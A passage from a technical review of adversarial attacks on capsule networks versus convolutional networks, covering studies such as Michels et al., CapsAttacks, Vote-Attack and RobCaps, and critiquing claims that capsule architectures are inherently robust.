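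The effect of the dataset is harder to explain because the capsule architecture changed with it. For MNIST, Michels and colleagues used the three-layer design of Sabour and colleagues with fewer filters. For Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, they added a second convolutional layer before the capsules. For CIFAR-10, they used a different network with three convolutional capsule layers and an extra "none of the above" category that can absorb irrelevant votes. The poor result on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the colour photographs, the deeper network, or both.

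They also did not report how much the norms varied between images or training runs. The difference between 0.51 and 0.50 on Fashion-MNIST is best treated as a tie. The gaps on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks are much larger and in the same direction.

### Attacks carried from one network to the other

Michels and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one network fooled the other. Carlini-Wagner perturbations did so for at most 3.8% of images in either direction. The rates were 0.9% to 14.1% for DeepFool and 8.8% to 26.1% for the boundary attack.

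These low rates are weak evidence that CNNs and CapsNets have different vulnerabilities. All three attacks look for the smallest change that crosses the attacked network's decision boundary, and any second network will usually have a slightly different boundary. A Carlini-Wagner transfer also counted only if the second network predicted the same wrong class. The study did not measure transfers between two separately trained CNNs or between two CapsNets, which would have provided a baseline.

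Universal perturbations transferred better, and they transferred more easily from CNNs to CapsNets than the reverse. This is surprising because the perturbations made on CNNs were smaller. On SVHN, for example, their mean norm was 2.46, compared with 8.59 for those made on the CapsNet. If small perturbations from a CNN can fool a CapsNet, an attack that uses the CapsNet's own gradients but needs much larger perturbations is probably searching inefficiently. The published transfer table does not make clear which network each row refers to, so only the direction of this result is reliable.

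In a two-dimensional plot, the universal perturbations for CNNs and those for CapsNets formed separate clusters. The two kinds of network may therefore respond to different patterns, even if neither is consistently harder to fool.

### A black-box attack on traffic signs

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, designed a targeted black-box attack for an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities but not its parameters. They tried it on two images from the German traffic sign dataset, against networks trained on all 43 classes. The attack makes changes where people are least likely to notice them, and it measures success by the gap

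$$\mathrm{GAP}=P(\text{target class})-\max P(\text{other classes}).$$

The gap is negative at first and becomes positive when the target class wins. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of brightness around each pixel and selects the 100 pixels with the highest values in each of the three colour channels. Changes are harder to see in busy regions.
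2. It tries making each selected value slightly brighter and slightly darker, and records the gap both times.
3. It multiplies the better improvement in the gap by the standard deviation to get a priority for that value.
4. It changes the 20 values with the highest priority by a fixed amount, equal to 10% of the image's maximum pixel value.

The attack stops when the total distortion $D$, in which each change is divided by the local standard deviation, exceeds a limit $D_{\max}$ set for each image. Testing 300 values in two directions takes about 600 queries per round, so an attack of 13 rounds needs about 7,800. A service that limits or monitors queries would be much harder to attack this way.

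Marchisio and colleagues compared a CapsNet with two CNNs, the five-layer LeNet and the nine-layer VGGNet. The journal version, *SeVuc* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2023), reports clean accuracies of 97.6% for the CapsNet, 91.3% for LeNet and 97.7% for VGGNet.

Marchisio and colleagues ran the attack on an image of a 120 km/h speed limit sign, with the distortion $D$ limited to 520. It fooled LeNet after 6 rounds and the CapsNet after 13, both within the limit. Against VGGNet, the distortion exceeded the limit after 3 rounds while the network still classified the image correctly, and the attack fooled it only after 9. With a "children crossing" sign, both the CapsNet and VGGNet were still correct when the distortion reached its limit. They concluded that the CapsNet was more robust than LeNet and slightly less robust than VGGNet.

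Whether the CapsNet or VGGNet appears more robust depends on how one measures the change to the image. Each round of the attack alters 20 values by the same amount. The attack made 260 alterations to fool the CapsNet and 180 to fool VGGNet, so the CapsNet was more robust by that count. The CapsNet's $D$ grew more slowly because the attack placed the changes in busier parts of the image, where they add less to $D$. The target classes also differed, since the attack had to make the CapsNet classify the sign as a "double curve" and VGGNet classify it as a 100 km/h limit.

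The CapsNet had low confidence, giving the speed limit sign a probability of 0.037, compared with 0.976 for VGGNet. Marchisio and colleagues recommend raising the confidence of CapsNets to make them more robust. But the low values may come from how the outputs were converted into probabilities. If a softmax is applied to 43 capsule lengths between 0 and 1, even a perfect answer, with one length at 1 and the rest at 0, gets only $e/(e+42)\approx 0.061$. All the reported values for the CapsNet are below this ceiling. If the softmax is the cause, rescaling the outputs would raise the confidence without moving any class boundary.

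The journal version adds a test on CIFAR-10 with DeepCaps (an 18-layer capsule network) and a 20-layer ResNet, both with a clean accuracy of 91.5%. On a picture of a truck, the attack fooled DeepCaps after 6 rounds and the ResNet after 5. On a picture of a bird, it fooled the ResNet after 9 rounds, just as the distortion reached its limit. DeepCaps was still correct at that point and failed after 14 rounds. Marchisio and colleagues judged DeepCaps less vulnerable.

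All these rankings are based on two example images per dataset. These examples show that the attack can work on capsule networks without access to their parameters, but they are far too few to establish which network is more robust.

### Claims of robustness in 2025

Recent work on capsule architectures still relies on simple robustness tests. In August 2025, *MSPCaps* introduced a capsule network that combines image features at several scales. It tests robustness with FGSM and a ten-step BIM attack on CIFAR-10, and the only outside comparison is the 2017 CapsNet. The network uses a ResNet to extract features, so an ordinary ResNet of similar size would have been the natural control.

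The large version, with 10.9 million parameters, kept a high accuracy as the attacks became stronger, but the small version, with 344,000 parameters, did not. The small version was more accurate than the old CapsNet on clean images (88.7% against 74.9%) but less accurate once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps. The two versions share the same basic design, so that design alone does not make a network robust.

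The large version's result also needs a stronger test. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 norm of up to 0.55, more than twice what Carlini-Wagner needed on average for the CapsNet of Michels and colleagues. The newer network may be harder to fool, but it had no adversarial training, so its high accuracy under an iterative attack may instead mean that the attack failed to find the adversarial examples. More steps, random restarts and a gradient-free attack would help to rule out the second explanation.

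In a 2025 thesis, Sabour goes further and claims that capsule networks are inherently robust. In the chapter on FlowCapsules, Sabour also credits their architecture with making them robust to viewpoint changes and adversarial attacks. That chapter first appeared as a conference paper in 2021, and Sabour explains that the thesis chapters were not significantly rewritten to reflect later research. The thesis has no new attack experiments on capsules to support the claim.

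One of the three works cited for inherent robustness is a 2023 publication by Marchisio and colleagues. It may be the traffic sign study or *RobCaps* (2023), but neither shows that capsule networks are inherently robust. The traffic sign study found one CapsNet slightly less robust than a CNN of similar accuracy and one deeper capsule network more robust than a ResNet, on two images each. *RobCaps* found that adversarial training made DeepCaps more robust, so the architecture alone had left room for improvement.

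De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also describe capsule networks as resistant to attacks that change a single pixel. Such resistance would not carry over to attacks that make small changes to many pixels at once, as all those compared here do. The experiments support the narrower claim that some capsule networks withstand some gradient-based attacks better than some CNNs.

### Why the SCAE does not fit into this ranking

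On MNIST, Dai and Xiong's OPT attack, using the prior presences, fooled the SCAE with a mean L2 norm of 1.08. Michels and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.40 for the CNN and 1.82 for the CapsNet. The SCAE therefore looks like the easiest of the three to fool, although the norms come from different attacks and different studies.

But OPT is untargeted, while Michels and colleagues used Carlini-Wagner to reach a random wrong class. DeepFool is also untargeted, and its norm for the CNN was 1.07, practically the same as for the SCAE, so the difference disappears when OPT is compared with DeepFool instead.

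On Fashion-MNIST, the order is reversed. OPT needed a perturbation norm of 1.42 for the SCAE, nearly three times what Carlini-Wagner needed for either of the other networks. But the SCAE classified only 63.2% of clean images correctly, compared with almost 93% for the CNN and the CapsNet. Dai and Xiong attacked only images that the SCAE had classified correctly, which may have been easier and therefore further from a decision boundary.

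The mask may increase the SCAE's perturbation norms, although the attack's easier goal reduces them. Because the mask prevents OPT from changing the black background, the attack may need larger changes on and around the object than an unrestricted attack would. The search procedures also differ. Michels and colleagues required Carlini-Wagner to pass the decision boundary by a set margin, which makes its perturbations larger, while OPT keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

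Even with the same attack settings, differences in the perturbation norms would reflect more than the use of capsules. The SCAE learns without labels and assigns classes by k-means, whereas the CNNs and CapsNets learn their class boundaries from labelled images. To isolate the effect of the capsules, an experimenter could train a conventional autoencoder without labels, apply k-means to its codes, and attack both autoencoders with the same mask and goal.

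## Attacks on the votes, and how capsule attacks differ from CNN attacks

Most of the attacks in these comparisons treat a CapsNet like any other classifier, following the gradient from the class scores back to the pixels and making no special use of the votes. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) measured how such an attack affects the votes, then designed one that targets them directly. On CIFAR-10, their CapsNet's robust accuracy fell from 17.3% under the first attack to 4.8% under the new one, so much of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack.

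The CapsNet builds on ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, and the comparison model is an ordinary ResNet-18. The CapsNet's convolutional layers produce 1,024 primary capsules of eight numbers each. Each primary capsule has a vote of sixteen numbers for each of the ten classes, and dynamic routing combines the votes into ten output capsules. The CapsNet classified 92.8% of clean images correctly, and the ResNet classified 92.2% correctly.

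### What an attack does to the votes

Gu, Wu and Tresp classified each vote $\hat u_{j|i}$ by the cosine of the angle between it and the output capsule $v_j$. A vote is positive if the cosine is above zero, negative if it is below zero, and an abstention if it is zero.

The cosine matters because the output capsule points in the same direction as the weighted sum of its votes, $s_j$. Taking the scalar product of $s_j$ with a unit vector in that direction gives

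$$\lVert s_j\rVert=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\lVert\hat u_{j|i}\rVert\,\cos\!\big(v_j,\hat u_{j|i}\big).$$

A vote's contribution is thus the product of its coupling weight, its length and the cosine of the angle between it and the output capsule. Even a long vote with a large weight adds nothing if it is perpendicular to the output capsule.

For the CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers divided the range of cosines from −1 to 1 into 100 bins and calculated the share of votes, their average length and their average coupling weight in each bin. On clean images, most votes for the correct class were positive. After a PGD attack on the output capsules, most had a cosine near zero, and the positive votes for the highest-scoring wrong class became longer and received larger coupling weights.

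In sixteen dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25. Votes that had merely stopped agreeing with one another would therefore also have cosines clustered around zero, so a cosine near zero does not mean that the attack turned each vote by exactly 90 degrees.

PGD searches for pixel changes that break up the agreement on the correct class and strengthen the votes for another. Hinton and colleagues had expected capsules to resist attack because many pose predictions are unlikely to agree by accident, but this search does not rely on accident. The transformation matrices stay fixed after training, so the attack can change votes only by changing the primary capsules, which the convolutional layers compute.

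### Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack

Gu, Wu and Tresp call the standard approach Caps-Attack. It uses the logarithm of each output capsule's length as a logit and applies the usual cross-entropy loss. For an image with correct label $y$, this gives

$$L_{\text{caps}}=-\log\frac{\lVert v_y\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert v_k\rVert}.$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation within the size limit that makes this loss as large as possible. Shortening the correct capsule or lengthening any other raises the loss. The attacker can use FGSM, PGD or another standard method for the search.

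Vote-Attack replaces the output capsule with a simpler quantity. It averages the $N$ votes for each class and applies the squashing function $g$ to the average:

$$\bar v_j=g\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat u_{j|i}\Big),\qquad L_{\text{vote}}=-\log\frac{\lVert\bar v_y\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\bar v_k\rVert}.$$

The formula contains no coupling weights, so the attacker can compute the loss and its gradient without running the routing loop. The attack still has to fool the complete network, including the routing.

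In this invented example, a network has three primary capsules and two classes, A and B, and each vote has only two numbers. The last two columns give the resulting lengths for A and B.

| Image | Votes for A | Votes for B | Average, then squash | Two routing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1.5, 0), (1.5, 0), (1.5, 0) | (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6), (0, −0.6) | A 0.69, B 0.04 | A 0.92, B 0.02 |
| Attacked | (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5), (0, −1.5) | (0.9, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.9, 0) | A 0.20, B 0.45 | A 0.35, B 0.72 |

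On the clean image, the average vote for A is (1.5, 0), which squashing reduces to a length of 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. On the attacked image, each vote for A is as long as before, but two now cancel. The average falls to (0.5, 0), which squashing reduces to a length of 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The loss $L_{\text{vote}}$ rises from 0.05 to 1.17. Routing produces different lengths than averaging but the same winner, so an image that an attacker finds using the averages also fools the full network.

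Gu, Wu and Tresp write that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed an attack specifically for CapsNets before theirs. Marchisio and colleagues attacked a CapsNet in 2019, but their method needs only output probabilities and would work on any classifier. Dai and Xiong's 2020 attack on the SCAE's object presences did use capsule outputs.

### How far robust accuracy falls

The researchers ran both attacks with six search methods, mostly using the default settings of the Foolbox toolbox. One of these methods, the momentum iterative method (MIM), is BIM with a running average of earlier gradients. The L-infinity norm was limited to 0.031 for CIFAR-10 (about 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale) and 0.047 for SVHN (about 12 steps). For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the L2 norm was limited to 1.0. The table gives the robust accuracy, averaged over five runs.

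| Search method | CIFAR-10: ResNet | CIFAR-10: Caps-Attack | CIFAR-10: Vote-Attack | SVHN: ResNet | SVHN: Caps-Attack | SVHN: Vote-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6% | 44.6% | 26.2% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 49.2% |
| BIM | 0.2% | 24.4% | 8.1% | 2.9% | 50.3% | 31.5% |
| MIM | 0% | 21.7% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 40.1% | 14.2% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 34.8% | 8.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.1% | 26.6% | 20.8% | 3.1% | 45.8% | 39.3% |
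| Carlini-Wagner | 0.2% | 18.9% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 44.3% | 27.9% |

Vote-Attack was stronger than Caps-Attack in all twelve comparisons. With PGD, it removed about three quarters of the CapsNet's lead over the ResNet on both datasets. The improvement was smallest with DeepFool, perhaps because Vote-Attack keeps the squashing function, whose curvature still makes DeepFool's linear approximation inaccurate.

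Larger perturbations do not explain the improvement under PGD, since the mean L2 norm on CIFAR-10 was 1.10 for Caps-Attack and 1.12 for Vote-Attack. The Carlini-Wagner norms of about 0.01 are harder to accept, because they amount to a twentieth of a brightness step per colour value, which would disappear when the image is saved with 256 levels. Michels and colleagues, using the same method and dataset, needed an average norm of 0.23 to fool their CapsNet.

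The gap between the capsule network and the ResNet remained wider under targeted attacks. With PGD and a random wrong class as the target, Caps-Attack succeeded on 65.9% of CIFAR-10 images and Vote-Attack on 75.4%, compared with almost 100% for the attack on the ResNet. On SVHN, the rates were 68.9%, 91.7% and 99.8%. A targeted attack has to lengthen one particular capsule, which is harder than getting any of the nine wrong ones to overtake the correct one.

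Gu, Wu and Tresp also attacked shifted and rotated images, since capsules are supposed to handle such changes well. With shifts of up to two pixels and rotations of up to 15 degrees, the CapsNet classified 86.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before an attack, 5.8% after Caps-Attack and 1.2% after Vote-Attack. They also attacked the original CapsNet of Sabour and colleagues on transformed MNIST digits, where it had a clear lead over a CNN before the attack. Vote-Attack almost eliminated that lead. Under FGSM with $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, the CNN's accuracy was 10.2%, while the CapsNet's was 15.6% with Caps-Attack and 10.4% with Vote-Attack.

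### The cost of an attack

How much time skipping the routing saves depends on the search method. Gu, Wu and Tresp measured these average times per CIFAR-10 image on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

| Search method | ResNet | Caps-Attack | Vote-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 ms | 17 ms | 15 ms |
| PGD | 325 ms | 472 ms | 415 ms |
| DeepFool | 187 ms | 608 ms | 295 ms |
| Carlini-Wagner | 409 ms | 613 ms | 448 ms |

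Vote-Attack takes 12% less time than Caps-Attack with PGD and 51% less with DeepFool. It is still slower than attacking the ResNet because the capsule network has to compute the votes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain that both voting and routing run slowly on graphics processors, which manufacturers have optimised for the operations in common architectures.

A slow attack does not show that a network is robust, but *OrthCaps* lists attack time and the number of model queries as measures of robustness, alongside accuracy. In its PGD test on CIFAR-10, it reports attack times of 346 seconds for its own network, 199 for a CapsNet and 17 for a CNN, with accuracies of 23.5%, 14.6% and 0.4%. An attacker with enough computing power can ignore the difference in time, and faster software would remove part of it. *QShield* (2026), which tests networks that combine quantum circuits with conventional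 layers, makes the same point about its own models and attributes the computation needed to attack them to the simulator.

### Does routing hide the gradient?

Gu, Wu and Tresp conjecture that routing obfuscates the gradients an attacker needs, which would explain why Caps-Attack is weaker than an attack on a CNN. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

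Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of gradients that are not useful to an attacker. Gradients may be missing or wrong, for example when an operation has no useful derivative. They may be random because the defence is random, or they may vanish or explode in a very deep computation, such as a loop that feeds each output back in as the next input. Routing is a loop of this kind, although a short one.

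Their warning signs also include one-step attacks that do better than iterative ones, black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones, a larger perturbation limit that does not help the attacker, and an attack without any limit that still fails on some images. The CapsNet does not show the first sign, since PGD was much stronger than FGSM, but transfer tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that it shows the second. In these tests, the researchers made images with PGD on one network and tried them on others, including VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN.

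| Network used to make the images | Fooled VGG-19 | Fooled ResNet-18 | Fooled CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| CapsNet, Caps-Attack | 35.6% | 37.6% | 46.4% |
| CapsNet, Vote-Attack | 41.5% | 43.5% | 55.3% |

Adversarial images made on a ResNet-18 fooled the CapsNet in 97.5% of cases. If this rate covers all test images, only 2.5% were still classified correctly, compared with 4.8% under the white-box Vote-Attack. The attack worked better with another network's gradients than with the CapsNet's own. *Fluently Lying* (2026) calls this pattern the primary sign of obfuscated gradients. In its own tests of an object detector, transferred attacks had almost no effect and white-box attacks had a strong one, which it counts as evidence against obfuscation.

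The results in the table also weaken the case for the CapsNet's remaining advantage. Adversarial images made using a ResNet-18 fooled the CapsNet as often as they fooled a ResNet-18, and those made using VGG-19 fooled the CapsNet more often. In an early black-box test by Hinton and colleagues, a capsule network also did no better than a second CNN.

Gu, Wu and Tresp attribute the high transfer rate from ResNet-18 to the CapsNet to their shared convolutional architecture. That cannot be the whole reason, because adversarial images made against VGG-19, which has a different architecture, still transferred in four out of five cases. Michels and colleagues had found much lower rates with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. PGD keeps increasing the loss within the perturbation limit, so its images usually end up well past the decision boundary.

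The paper does not explain why the Vote-Attack images in the table fooled the CapsNet in only 55.3% of cases, when the white-box attack left only 4.8% of images correctly classified. The transfer tests may have used a separately trained CapsNet as the target, but the paper does not say so. If they did, even images made for one CapsNet transfer poorly to another.

### How the gradient might go wrong

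The transfer results support obfuscation but do not show that the routing loop causes it. An earlier analysis makes one version of that explanation less likely. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, examined the gradient of the loss with respect to a vote after $K$ routing passes. It has one term that treats the coupling weights as constants and another that accounts for the way the vote changes those weights. They derived the approximation

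$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat u_{m|i}}\approx C\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m}\,\frac{\partial v_m}{\partial s_m}\,c_{im},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $c_{im}$ is the final coupling weight. The second term can therefore be left out. On MNIST, gradients with and without it looked similar for randomly chosen votes. If this also holds for the CIFAR-10 network, backpropagating through the loop gives nearly the same gradient as treating the weights as fixed numbers, so the loop itself does little to distort it.

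The coupling weights could still be a problem for an attacker, because they multiply the gradient. All else being equal, a vote with a weight of 0.01 gets a fiftieth of the gradient of a vote with a weight of 0.5. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) found that sparse coupling weights make most gradients between capsule layers very small, which hinders training when a network has several such layers. An attacker would have a similar difficulty, because the gradient would mostly reflect the votes that matter for the current image and give little information about votes that could become important after a few more steps of the attack.

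Squashing offers another explanation, which Gu, Wu and Tresp did not test separately. In the first routing pass, each vote has a weight of 1/10, whereas Vote-Attack gives it a weight of 1/1,024. The input to the squashing function is therefore about 100 times shorter in Vote-Attack. For an input of length $l$, the slope of the log length after squashing is

$$\frac{d}{dl}\log\frac{l^2}{1+l^2}=\frac{2}{l\,(1+l^2)} .$$

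At $l = 3$ the slope is 0.07, and at $l = 0.3$ it is 6.1. Under Caps-Attack, the slope is therefore almost zero for a long correct capsule but steep for the short capsules of the other classes. The attack may mainly lengthen the wrong capsules and do little to shorten the correct one. Vote-Attack avoids this imbalance because it makes all the inputs short. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the routing weights but divide $s_j$ by 100 before squashing. If this attack did as well as Vote-Attack, squashing would be the main obstacle.

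Athalye and colleagues recommend a different remedy for bad gradients, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the layer that causes the problem with a smoother approximation when computing the gradient. They found that using the approximation in both directions was often much less effective, or did not work at all. Vote-Attack replaces the routing in both directions and still works well. This may be because routing is the last step and the votes already belong to classes, so the average vote approximates the final output fairly well. Gu, Wu and Tresp considered BPDA but thought that several routing passes were hard to approximate. A natural test would be an attack that uses real routing forwards and equal weights backwards.

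### The same network at 43% and at 4%

Vote-Attack combines the votes before it computes the loss. Gu, Wu and Tresp also tried two variants. The first squashes each vote separately and then averages the results, and it reduced robust accuracy to 4.1%. The second computes a loss for every primary capsule's votes and averages the losses:

$$L_{\text{separate}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(g(\hat u_{\cdot|i}),\,y\big).$$

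This variant left a robust accuracy of 43.3% with the same network, dataset, perturbation limit and search method (PGD) as before.

Gu, Wu and Tresp explain that a few votes dominate the average loss and therefore the gradient. Suppose one primary capsule's votes give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another's give it 0.01. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit is 1 minus the probability in magnitude, or 0.10 for the first capsule and 0.99 for the second. The gradient is therefore about ten times as large for the capsule whose votes already favour a wrong class, so the attack can raise the average loss a great deal without changing the network's final prediction.

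If the researchers had tried only this variant, they could have reported a CapsNet with 43.3% robust accuracy against 0% for an equally accurate CNN. In the same study, a ResNet needed adversarial training to reach a similar 43.9%. *QShield* found a milder version of the problem in 2026. Attacks using losses based on the margin between classes were much weaker against its networks than attacks using cross-entropy, so a test with a single margin loss would have exaggerated the networks' lead over a CNN. Stronger attacks with 100 steps narrowed that lead to 2.7 percentage points on MNIST and 7.2 on CIFAR-10.

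Gu, Wu and Tresp do not conclude from their results that CapsNets are more robust than CNNs, and write that it is "too early" to say so. One sentence in the paper appears to state the opposite: "we did claim CapsNets are more robust for two reasons". The word "not" must be missing, because both reasons are grounds for caution. The CapsNet's transformation matrices add about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the size of a ResNet-18, and a future attack may lower its robust accuracy further. Gu (2022), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, is more definite and writes that CapsNets do not perform better than CNNs and that dynamic routing can even harm robustness.

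### Four targets compared

Attacks on CNNs, CapsNets and the SCAE differ mainly in which quantity the attacker tries to change. The times below are for PGD and come from Gu, Wu and Tresp. Dai and Xiong report step counts but no times.

| Target | Loss | Correct label needed | Stage skipped | Cost per image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN logits | Cross-entropy, or the gap between class scores | Yes | None, or the final softmax | 325 ms | Gradients vanish when the network is fully confident |
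| CapsNet output capsules | Cross-entropy on log lengths | Yes | None | 472 ms | Routing or squashing makes the gradient a poor guide |
| CapsNet votes | Cross-entropy on the squashed average vote | Yes | Routing | 415 ms | A few votes dominate if each has its own loss |
| SCAE object presences | Sum of the presences in the active set $S$ | No | K-means classifier | GDU 100 steps, PSC up to 200, OPT up to 2,700 | Presences fall but the label stays the same |

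Needing a label is a small obstacle in practice, because an attacker who doesn't know the correct class can use the network's prediction on the clean image instead.

CNNs can also give an attacker poor gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on voting ballots. A small CNN and a ResNet-20 often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and limited numerical precision then made the gradient zero. A modified loss fixed this. Attacks on SCAEs face a related problem because presences close to 1 have small slopes.

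All four attacks change the class by using gradients backpropagated through a convolutional network to the pixels. Capsules add structure after that network, but its errors still reach them. They also give the attacker a choice of targets between the convolutional layers and the label. In a CapsNet, the transformation matrices assign every vote to a class, so the attacker can skip the routing and still know which votes to weaken. The SCAE's part capsules have no such link to a class, so an attacker has to go through the Set Transformer and can skip only the final classifier.

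The losses also affect different capsules. An attacker using cross-entropy gains from both weakening the correct class and strengthening a wrong one, and both effects appear in the vote measurements. GDU and OPT aim only to lower the presences in $S$, so any rise in the presences of other capsules is a side effect.

Vote-Attack must be adapted for some capsule networks. With EM routing, a separate activation represents whether an entity is present. Gu, Wu and Tresp suggest attacking those activations but did not test this. Two newer designs are good candidates for a similar attack. *OrthCaps* uses a sparse form of softmax that can set coupling weights to exactly zero, and a vote with zero weight passes no gradient directly back from the output. In *MSPCaps*, fine details affect the output only through the coupling weights, and the routing keeps only the best match in each group of fine-scale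 capsules, so the gradient for fine details has few paths to the pixels. The robustness tests of both networks use standard attacks on the complete model, the kind that left Gu, Wu and Tresp's CapsNet with 17.3% accuracy.

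## Experiments that remove one component at a time

Comparing a whole capsule network with a CNN can show which is harder to fool, but not why, because the networks differ in several ways. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) lists five differences between the CapsNet of Sabour and colleagues and an ordinary CNN. The CapsNet has a separate transformation matrix for each primary capsule, dynamic routing, a squashing function, a loss based on capsule lengths (the margin loss), and an additional loss for reconstructing the image. Any one of these might make the network more robust while the others have no effect or make it less robust.

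An ablation experiment removes or replaces one component, retrains the network and repeats the test. The change in score is the component's contribution to that network on that test. Attacks complicate this because removing a component can also change how well the attacker's search works. If routing gives the attacker poor gradients, as the experiments with Vote-Attack suggest, a CapsNet without routing may do worse under PGD even though its adversarial examples are no closer to the clean images.

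### DeepCaps against a CNN of the same depth

In *RobCaps*, Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues compared the original CapsNet, the deeper DeepCaps, a ResNet-20, and a CNN as deep as DeepCaps but without capsules. They trained the networks on MNIST, GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10, using the same data augmentation and training settings. They then tested the networks under white-box attacks and, separately, on images randomly shifted, rotated by up to 20 degrees and zoomed by up to 20%. For MNIST, they instead used affNIST, an existing set of transformed digits.

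| Accuracy | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images, DeepCaps | 87.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| Transformed images, ResNet-20 | 96.4% | 89.8% | 75.8% |
| PGD, DeepCaps | 1.2% | 50.4% | 37.5% |
| PGD, ResNet-20 | 86.8% | 19.0% | 1.4% |

The PGD limits $\varepsilon$ were 0.05 for MNIST, 0.02 for the traffic signs and 0.005 for CIFAR-10, or about 13, 5 and 1 brightness steps out of 255. The paper also gives 81.1% for DeepCaps on transformed traffic signs, which would not change the ranking. DeepCaps was far easier to fool than the ResNet on MNIST and far harder on the other two datasets. The original CapsNet withstood PGD better than DeepCaps, so adding capsule layers did not help against PGD. On CIFAR-10, CapsNet's clean accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

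The Carlini-Wagner attack gave a different ranking on MNIST. Each cell in the table below shows the mean L2 norm of the perturbations, followed by the share of 500 sampled images for which the attack fooled the network. The table includes two modified versions of DeepCaps, which test the effect of routing.

| Network | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CapsNet | 1.59, 98.6% | 1.31, 100% | – |
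| DeepCaps, three routing passes | 1.24, 86.8% | 1.16, 98.8% | 0.34, 100% |
| DeepCaps, one pass | 1.62, 74.0% | 1.27, 84.1% | 0.46, 100% |
| DeepCaps, self-routing in the last layer | 2.28, 48.6% | 1.02, 54.4% | 0.52, 99.2% |
| CNN of the same depth | 0.95, 100% | 0.59, 100% | 0.23, 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.94, 100% | 0.34, 100% | 0.12, 100% |

Both capsule networks needed larger perturbations than either CNN on every dataset with results. The low shares of images fooled by the Carlini-Wagner attack are only limited evidence of robustness. The attack has no limit on perturbation size, so a failure only means that the search stopped too early, and the researchers allowed at most 10 iterations on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. PGD fooled the standard DeepCaps on nearly 99% of MNIST images, presumably including most of those on which the Carlini-Wagner attack failed. However, the Carlini-Wagner attack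 was targeted, which made its task harder if PGD was untargeted.

The CNN of the same depth comes closest to an ablation of capsules. It did worse than DeepCaps under PGD on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 at every perturbation size, and *RobCaps* attributes the difference to capsules. But the CNN also uses batch normalisation instead of squashing, and it is trained with cross-entropy and no reconstruction loss. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, cite experiments in which batch normalisation made networks less robust to attack, so it could explain part of the CNN's weakness. Testing a CNN with squashing, or a DeepCaps trained without reconstruction, would help separate the effects of these differences from the effect of capsules.

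Transferred attacks provide some evidence that DeepCaps is robust, and this evidence does not depend on its own gradients. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, PGD images made on the ResNet harmed DeepCaps less than images made on DeepCaps harmed the ResNet. Gu, Wu and Tresp found the opposite with a different capsule network. Images made on a ResNet fooled their ResNet-based CapsNet almost every time. The two studies used different capsule designs and perturbation limits, so either result may apply only to the network tested.

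### DeepCaps with and without routing

The researchers removed routing by cutting the number of passes from three to one. The weights stay equal, as they are in the first pass, and the capsules, votes and squashing remain.

Removing routing barely changed the clean accuracy. On transformed images, the version without routing was more accurate by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, 0.4 on traffic signs and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. These gaps are small enough to have come from random initialization, and *RobCaps* reports no repeated runs.

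Under PGD, routing helped slightly on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. It says accuracy fell faster without routing, which would favour routing, but it presents this as a contrast with MNIST and concludes that routing does not help on harder datasets. That conclusion makes sense only if routing hurt on CIFAR-10, so the sentence probably swaps the versions with and without routing.

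The Carlini-Wagner results suggest that removing routing improves robustness on all three datasets. The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-10, because the attack fooled both versions on every image but needed a 35% larger perturbation for the one without routing. Hidden gradients cannot easily explain this difference, because they would have made the network with routing look stronger. However, the attack used only five iterations, which is too few to find the smallest perturbations. Running Vote-Attack on both versions would be a better test.

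Self-routing had the lowest shares of fooled images, but on traffic signs it also had the smallest mean norm. If that mean covers only successful attacks, it excludes the nearly half of the images on which the search failed, and those may well have needed the largest changes. The results are consistent with Hahn and colleagues' finding that a capsule network can work without agreement between votes, but this search was too short to confirm it.

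### Transformed and overlapping digits

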